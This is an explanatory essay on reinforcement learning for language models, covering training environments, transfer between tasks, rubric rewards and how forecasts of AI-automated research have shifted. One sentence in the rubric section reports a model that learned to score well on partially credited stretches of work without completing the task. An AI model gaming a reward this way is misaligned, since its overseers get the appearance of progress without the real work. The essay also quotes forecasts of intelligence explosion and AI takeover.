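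4. The developer writes a grader, which runs two sets of tests. Some failed before the fix and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass.
5. The developer closes loopholes. If the project's later history is still in the container, for instance, the model can look up the real fix.
6. The laboratory starts many identical copies of the container, and the model attempts the task separately in each one, reading files, editing them and running programs.
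7. The grader scores every attempt, and an algorithm such as GRPO updates the model.

A task also has to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts. At 2 per cent, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of including a success. Once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, the laboratory may replace the task with harder ones.

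### Checking and practising

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a model can practise it many times in parallel from the same starting point. Containers allow this because they are very easy to copy, and Patel thinks people underrate how much that matters.

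| | Cheap to repeat | Costly or impossible to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | Mathematics, programming, logic puzzles | Purchases on live websites, court cases, elections |
| Hard to check | Essays, condolence letters | Managing people, long-term strategy |

Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites. It's easy to check whether a model ordered the right item, yet in June 2026 computer use was improving much more slowly than coding. Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model from practising on its checkout page, so laboratories train models on clones of websites and applications.

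The price of clones can't explain much of the lag. SemiAnalysis reported that a cloned website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, which is very little for a leading laboratory. A clone can support hundreds of tasks, and if it supports 200, it adds only $100 to the cost of each. Even a $300,000 replica of a complex product like Slack would add only $1,500 per task.

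Quality is a more likely obstacle. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many clones are too buggy to be useful. Patel also mentions two causes unrelated to practice: models see much less good visual data in pretraining, and video fills up their context faster than text. So computer use supports the distinction only moderately. Patel expects computer use to improve a lot once models can build accurate clones themselves.

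The distinction is more convincing for tasks like winning an election or starting a company. The result becomes clear only after months or years, and nobody can run the same election 16 times to find out which decisions mattered.

### Does practice transfer?

Laboratories may not need an environment for every job. Patel says they are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem despite mistakes. If that works, a model could learn to run a business without practising on businesses.

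Most early tests of transfer used short problems with one right answer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six fields, one field at a time. Maths, programming and science improved even when the training came from another field. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables needed training in their own field. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern. Maths gained from every field, science gained less, and logic and puzzles gained almost nothing from the others.

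The difference can be very large on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six fields scored 39 per cent on these puzzles. Two models that other researchers had trained mainly on maths, starting from the same family of base models, scored 1 per cent or less.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models improve so easily at maths, programming and science because their pretraining data included so much of all three. If so, a gain in maths after training on something else is weak evidence of a general skill, since the training may just bring out maths the model learned in pretraining.

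Training a model in one field can also make it worse at another. When Cheng and colleagues trained on mostly hard maths problems instead of a mixture, the score on AIME rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, was 73.1 per cent instead of 82.3. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training raised an average puzzle score from 9 to between 21 and 24 per cent but made programming worse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) looked at more than 20 open models that were good at maths and found that only some had carried their gains over to other fields.

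Agents are closer to what the laboratories are betting on. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five environments, including a web shop and a simulated household, and tested them in all five. The models' skills transferred very well within an environment. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17 to 78 per cent. But skills transferred poorly between environments, and training on a grid-world game cut the same model's shopping score from 29 to 10 per cent.

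Two studies from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, are more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer support department and reported gains on three outside tests.

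*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tested a different skill, predicting how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A model trained only on command-line terminals also got better at predicting three other kinds of environment.

| | Gain on the kind of task trained | Average gain elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi and colleagues, average of ten runs | 46 points | 3.4 points |
| Mehta and colleagues | 17.5 points | 5.4 points |
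| *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* | 11.4 points | 6.2 points |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | 14.2 points | 9.4 points |

The tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement, so the rows are only roughly comparable. They still fit the idea that larger models and more varied training transfer better. But Surge AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Mehta and colleagues did only one training run. Before reinforcement learning, their model had also learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, which may account for some of the transfer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the gains on other tasks appeared within ten training steps, so the model may mostly have been learning what kind of answer the task called for.

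Mehta and colleagues also found that, on the software tasks, their model ran a formal test in 73.3 per cent of attempts, up from 37.5 per cent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Checking your work and making small changes are useful habits in almost any job, and they may transfer more easily than knowledge of a particular field.

Training on one task also helps more with another when the two are similar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six social tasks, two of which involved haggling over prices. Training on one haggling task raised the score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on the second raised the score on the first by less, and its average effect across the other five tasks was close to zero.

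Laboratories can partly compensate for weak transfer by training one model on many fields at once. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six fields worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. However, someone still has to build the tasks for each field.

People in the industry disagree about transfer, and most have a commercial interest. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive said in February 2026 that models already generalise well beyond what they can verify. The same month, a product head at Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026) that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations" (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale AI sells environments and would presumably sell fewer if models generalised well.

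### Why build all this by hand?

Some writers see the demand for environments as evidence that advanced AI is further away. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compared this demand to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote experts' rules directly into software. Laboratories now pay experts for examples and practice tasks instead. Millidge concluded that the models still lacked the core ability to learn that a general AI would need, and moved towards slightly longer timelines.

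Patel presented this as a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance. If they won't, human-level AI isn't close. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently. A job also contains hundreds of such small judgements, which a person learns without a new training programme for each.

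I think this argument shows that current models learn inefficiently, but it is weaker evidence about how much they can do. A laboratory can teach a model a skill once and then use it in every copy, so even very wasteful teaching may be worthwhile. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers, but not for skills specific to one company.

A stronger reply is that reinforcement learning only has to produce a very good AI researcher, and copies of that researcher can then work out how to make AI learn efficiently. One of Patel's two answers in 2025 was that laboratories wouldn't teach models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected that plan to work. This isn't very persuasive, because a company can pursue automated research and still want customers who need slides.

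OpenAI's models produced groundbreaking results in mathematics in 2026 without learning the way a child does. This makes it much harder to believe the other answer, that a system without a child's ability to learn is very unlikely to solve a problem that has defeated researchers for decades. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a more specific objection from Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI. Reed argues that AI research depends on skills such as judging which experiments are worth running and managing huge computing clusters, and that much of the data needed to teach these skills doesn't exist yet. Collecting it could take months or years. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects AI to find more efficient learning methods quickly, since human learning shows that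 such methods are possible.

Patel has since moved much closer to the optimists. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel attributed this change partly to AI's progress on verifiable tasks and what that progress implied for AI research.

### Scoring work that no program can check

Some answers can be worded in too many ways for exact matching but are still easy to compare with a correct answer. For science questions, Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. This method can check free-text answers, but somebody still has to know the right answer.

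A rubric doesn't need one. It lists what a good response should contain, and a language model usually judges each item. A simple version gives

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

For a condolence letter, the criteria might be that it recalls something specific about the person who died (weight 3), offers practical help (weight 2) and doesn't tell the reader how to feel (weight 1). A letter that meets only the first and third scores 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

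A letter could meet all three criteria and still be awful, so training can improve letters only as far as the rubric and the judge can distinguish good ones from bad ones. RLHF has the same limit, although a rubric makes the standard explicit and lets experts write it.

Rubrics can be useful even where answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in maths solutions that reach the correct final answer.

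Breaking a task into criteria also helps with the exploration limit. Mehta and colleagues' starting model fully completed only 16.8 per cent of the tasks at least once in four attempts. With partial credit and a small reward for trying to use the tools, it received some reward on 82.7 per cent of the tasks. But partial credit is easy to get wrong. In an earlier version that scored unfinished stretches of work, the model learned to do well on those stretches instead of finishing the task.

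### Environments written by AI

If models can write good environments, the supply of checkable tasks could grow very quickly. DeepSeek has already trained agents on model-generated tasks. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole puzzle environments as programs. In one, the solver must find the path across a grid of numbers with the smallest total, moving only right or down. The program can produce any number of new grids, make them larger to raise the difficulty, and calculate the exact answer for each.

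Claude wrote eight environments for each of about 100 topics. It then judged whether each environment's questions were clear and its checking was sound, and revised the environments that failed. The researchers also removed environments that didn't get harder when their difficulty setting was raised. Of the roughly 800 environments, 418 remained.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the survivors improved from 65.9 to 75.2 per cent on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 9.8 to 14.0 per cent on AIME. The Big-Bench Hard gain is less impressive because many of the topics came from looking at that benchmark's problems. The AIME gain is in maths, where scores seem to improve whatever a model trains on.

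Code made a better checker than a model's own answers. Training with checking programs improved the Big-Bench Hard score by 14 per cent in relative terms, compared with 4 per cent for training with solutions that Claude had written. Claude can write a program that solves the grid exactly even if it would make mistakes working through it in words, so a model can set problems that it can't reliably solve by reasoning alone.

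This advantage mostly disappears when no short program can check the result. It's also hard to know how many bad environments got through, because the model that wrote them also judged them.

Companies that sell environments warn against relying on quantity. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that mass-produced tasks are less varied and less informative. The company estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task in training, so a useless $200 task wastes twelve times its price in compute. The head of Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading laboratories, told Transformer that expertise is scarce and that working too fast will "just produce slop". Both companies benefit if laboratories believe this, but their warning has some support, since nearly half of Claude's puzzle environments failed the filters.

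### Which fields can go furthest

Laboratories are unlikely to run out of checkable tasks soon in mathematics and programming, the areas with the most room for new ones. Models can write new problems, programs can check many of the answers, and practice takes few resources. The greater risk is that training on more of these tasks will stop improving models in other areas. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as others.

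Office work on a computer probably comes next. Models can practise on software clones, and in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, training on a few hundred tasks produced a sizeable gain. But the trained model still completed only 27.5 per cent of the office tasks held out of training.

Models can get better at writing, advice and other work that depends on judgement as the graders improve, but there is little evidence yet about how much better. Progress will probably be slowest in business, politics and other fields where results take months and nobody can repeat the attempt. Reinforcement learning can help there mainly through transfer from training on other tasks, which so far works best when the tasks are similar.

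AI research tasks fall into more than one of these groups. Training a small language model as quickly as possible is easy to score and cheap to repeat, and developers already use it as an environment. Choosing which idea deserves a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to score and expensive to repeat.

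## Has reinforcement learning brought forward the forecasts of advanced AI?

The claim that reinforcement learning has shortened timelines can mean that very capable AI will arrive sooner than it would have without this kind of training, or that forecasters moved their dates because of it. Either can be true without the other. A forecaster who assumed in 2022 that laboratories would soon find a way to train reasoning had no reason to change their date when o1 came out, however much o1 sped up progress. Another forecaster, who extends a line on a chart, might move their date by years when the line steepens without asking why it steepened.

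To show that reinforcement learning has changed when advanced AI will arrive, one has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without it, allowing for what the laboratories would have done with the same money and staff. Forecasters' stated reasons may be enough to show that they responded to reinforcement learning, and so may an input to their models that it changed.

### The time horizon

Several of the best-known forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task in human working time. A simple version of the curve is

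chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on one-hour tasks, so it has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. If b is 0.66, the 80 per cent horizon is only about half an hour.

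According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks used to measure time horizons involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The time horizon therefore probably reflects the effects of reinforcement learning better than it reflects progress on messier work.

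From 2019, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR noted early on that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had data from only six models. In January 2026 it released a new version of its task set, with more long tasks and some flawed ones removed, and the results confirmed the faster trend. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

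Understanding AI gives the horizons of some well-known models, from which one can work out rough doubling times:

| | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

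GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours, 90 times GPT-4's, although the two models had similar pretraining losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models of late 2026 are at or beyond that limit, which is one reason forecasters have started looking for other measures.

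### What the faster trend is worth in years

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well each predicted the results of later ones. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best described progress on Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

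That result is evidence about the effect of reasoning models, not of reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI points out that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it, and suggests that laboratories haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the result would support the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change of pace.

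The two lines give a crude estimate of how far reinforcement learning brought progress forward. The best non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's table is GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 in February 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At the non-reasoning pace of 6 points a year, gaining those 25 or so points would have taken a little over four years, so a model as good as Fable 5 would have arrived around April 2029, nearly three years later than Fable 5 did.

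Three years is probably an overestimate of the gain from reinforcement learning. Pretraining improved quickly in 2026 and contributed to Fable 5's score. The slow trend also comes from a period when laboratories were shifting effort from ordinary models to reasoning. If they had put that effort into pretraining or expert demonstrations, ordinary models might have improved by 9 points a year instead of 6, and a model like Fable 5 would have been due in December 2027. Reinforcement learning would then have brought it forward by 18 months. These estimates are based only on scores from tests that are easy to mark.

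### The published dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion in 2027. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the scenario charted progress on a scale like METR's and had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people several months.

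In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, but it has moved them earlier in every update since. The table shows the dates by which two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, saw a 50% chance that an "automated coder" would have arrived. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

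| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians are very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the April change. The group switched to METR's new version of the horizon and added three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

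A simple extrapolation shows why the doubling time matters. Suppose the 80 per cent horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year shortens this by 9 months, while cutting the doubling time to 4 months shortens it by 19. The group's model is more complicated, because it also includes AI speeding up AI research, but it is similarly sensitive to the trend.

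By August the group had grown dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The update also added a method based on AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts became only slightly earlier.

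The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. According to Zvi, Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group's biggest reason for the change was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

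Other people also changed their forecasts that month. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, said that very rapid progress was on course to begin very soon and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Ege Erdil expected slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

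The AI Futures Project didn't list reinforcement learning among its reasons in April, or in the summaries at the top of its August and November updates. The writers who do name it have mostly used it to argue for later dates. Ord thought it scaled so poorly that progress would slow, and Millidge and Patel, writing in 2025, saw the hand-built environments it needs as a sign that models couldn't yet learn as people do. Matheus Popst, a forum commenter, makes the related argument that the faster recent trend may reflect a temporary boost from scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. If so, it would be a mistake to extrapolate the trend. One of Patel's main reasons for changing his mind in November was progress on tasks that a program can check, which comes closest to crediting reinforcement learning with an earlier date.

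The forecasters changed their forecasts because of longer time horizons, better coding agents and faster research, not because somebody persuaded them that reinforcement learning works. Reinforcement learning probably helped to produce all three developments, and how much of the shift to credit to it depends on how much it contributed to each.

### From coding agents to faster research

Since August the AI Futures Project's dates have depended less on what models can do by themselves and more on how much they speed up work on the next model. Reinforcement learning deserves some credit for that speed-up if all of the following are true:

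1. Reinforcement learning made coding agents useful.
2. Coding agents let researchers get more done.
3. The extra work makes new models improve faster.

Anthropic's records fit the claim about coding agents. The amount of code its typical engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In reinforcement learning environments, coding agents practise running a program, reading the error and trying again. But the timing of the rise doesn't show how much of it came from that practice and how much from better base models and tools, and a useful agent probably needed all three.

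How much more the researchers get done is harder to measure. METR ran randomised trials in which experienced developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. Early-2025 models slowed them down. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that newer models sped developers up materially, but the trial no longer measured the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which AI would help most. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Lifland and colleagues cite a measured speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which is probably too low because of these missing developers and tasks.

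Surveys give much higher figures, which are probably overestimates. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, reports that Anthropic's researchers put their speed-up at a median of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd doubts the absolute numbers, because software engineers in METR's earlier study greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) instead estimated the effect of an eightfold increase in code. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found a gain of more than 2 times in a researcher's total output under all the standard economic models he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

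OpenAI's figures are more direct, since they cover tasks that its staff really gave to agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks people chose to hand over. Success also varied a lot by type of work:

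| | Tasks completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 29 per cent matters because building environments is the main manual labour in reinforcement learning. Agents are still poor at it, but if they learned to do it well, reinforcement learning would be producing its own training environments.

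People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers developed some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. Those in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, credited every idea they named to a person. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

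Whether this extra output makes models improve faster depends on what else research needs, above all computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed the formula

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers' labour four times as productive and compute for experiments stays the same, progress is 2.1 times as fast. Doubling productivity makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast from labour alone, AI would have to make labour about 2.6 times as productive. Kwa's estimate and the lower survey results are in that range. The highest of Anthropic's informal polls, in which staff reported working up to 12 times as fast, would imply that the company is progressing almost four times as fast, and nobody has measured a speedup close to that.

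Epoch AI dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024. Popst points out that this is at least 18 months before coding agents were of much use to AI researchers, so the acceleration can't have come from AI speeding up research. If reinforcement learning caused it, it did so directly, by making the models better. Any effect through faster research has come since then, mostly in 2026.

Reinforcement learning may also speed up AI progress by increasing revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, nine months after its release. Such revenue pays for chips and staff, which speed up all kinds of AI progress.

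### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study at Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 people and analysed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

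The public part of the argument relies on Anthropic's AECI scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that interval does not capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

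METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but faster growth in compute for experiments could still have contributed. Naam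 cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano for a similar view about spending in general, and adds that some of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals.

To judge reinforcement learning's effect, it matters most what caused the earlier part of the acceleration. METR says that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic around then would fit, but so would an improvement in pretraining. Anthropic shared data with METR that could help decide between these explanations. METR's list of that data, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes historical figures on efficiency and model strength for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's report by saying that the information could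 help other developers go faster, so the most useful figures on how much reinforcement learning contributed may exist but be secret.

OpenAI's figures make a general doubling look doubtful. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report. That is only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the whole field from late 2024. But a one-year average would hardly show a very recent change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents still worked fewer hours than its human researchers in June 2026. By September's report, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday by a human researcher.

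Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This is good evidence that having AI write the code isn't enough to speed up research. But DeepMind's position seems to be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

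Even on METR's figures, AI-assisted research hasn't yet saved much time. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI progress was 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 as it would have been without AI assistance, and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the rise was steady, the average was 1.45, which amounts to 2.7 months' worth of extra progress over the six months. Lifland moved his date by about three years, and nearly all of that shift comes from his expectations about future acceleration.

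### Benchmark tasks and real ones

Naam objects that the charts behind these forecasts describe benchmarks, and that real research looks very different. He estimates from the companies' own data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the capability index to METR's scale gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google one. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist in the same field might be up to ten times as fast.

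A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published success rates suggest that he is right about 80 per cent reliability and that the forecasters are nearly right about 50 per cent. The last two rows here come from fitting the curve given earlier to the first two, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths:

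| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50 per cent horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to what Lifland assumed in April, while the 80 per cent horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones, perhaps because the request was unclear or a tool broke. Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and people may have given the agents different kinds of work in October. But the 17-minute figure is close to Naam's own estimate, which allows for unclear requests and broken tools.

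Which horizon matters depends on how a laboratory uses its agents. A researcher who checks the results can gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task, but a laboratory that wants to do without the researcher needs far greater reliability. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of fully automated research than to METR's finding that AI already assists researchers. They also count more against the April forecast, which extrapolated time horizons, than against the November one, which relied mainly on METR's estimate of the pace of progress.

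### What rivals would have done

The estimate of nearly three years compared the real world with one in which nobody ever used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. If OpenAI hadn't done it in 2024, another company would almost certainly have done it before long. DeepSeek had already published GRPO when o1 came out, and it released R1 four months after the first version of o1. Google had released a reasoning model by then, and Anthropic followed in February 2025.

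Suppose some level of ability is 30 points above today's on the capability index, and progress is 14 points a year with reinforcement learning and 6 without it.

| When laboratories start using reinforcement learning | Time to gain 30 points |
| --- | --- |
| Now | 26 months |
| Six months from now | 29 months |
| Never | 60 months |

Reinforcement learning brings advanced AI forward by 34 months compared with never having it, but by a little over 3 months compared with having it six months later. Progress continues during the delay, so each month of delay pushes advanced AI back by only 1 − 6/14, or 0.57, of a month.

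The delay from starting reinforcement learning late could be even shorter, because chips and base models would keep improving in the meantime. This would build up unused potential, known as an overhang, and developers could then catch up quickly, much as the first reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores.

It could also be larger, because the charts OpenAI released with o1 showed its rivals that the method worked and that more compute made it work better. Without that demonstration, other companies might have taken much longer than four months. At the same rates, a two-year delay would have set progress back by about 14 months.

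AI's growing role in research doesn't by itself lengthen an early delay. If the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, a three-month delay today pushes back every later milestone by three months. If it also depends on data centres that companies are building anyway, the delay shrinks, because developers have more computing power by the time they reach each milestone.

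## Is ability gained by reinforcement learning riskier than ability gained by imitation?

If reinforcement learning makes advanced AI arrive sooner, safety researchers will have less time to prepare. A model that gained its abilities by reinforcement learning could also be more dangerous than an equally capable model that gained them by imitation. If so, reinforcement learning would do harm even if it didn't speed up AI progress.

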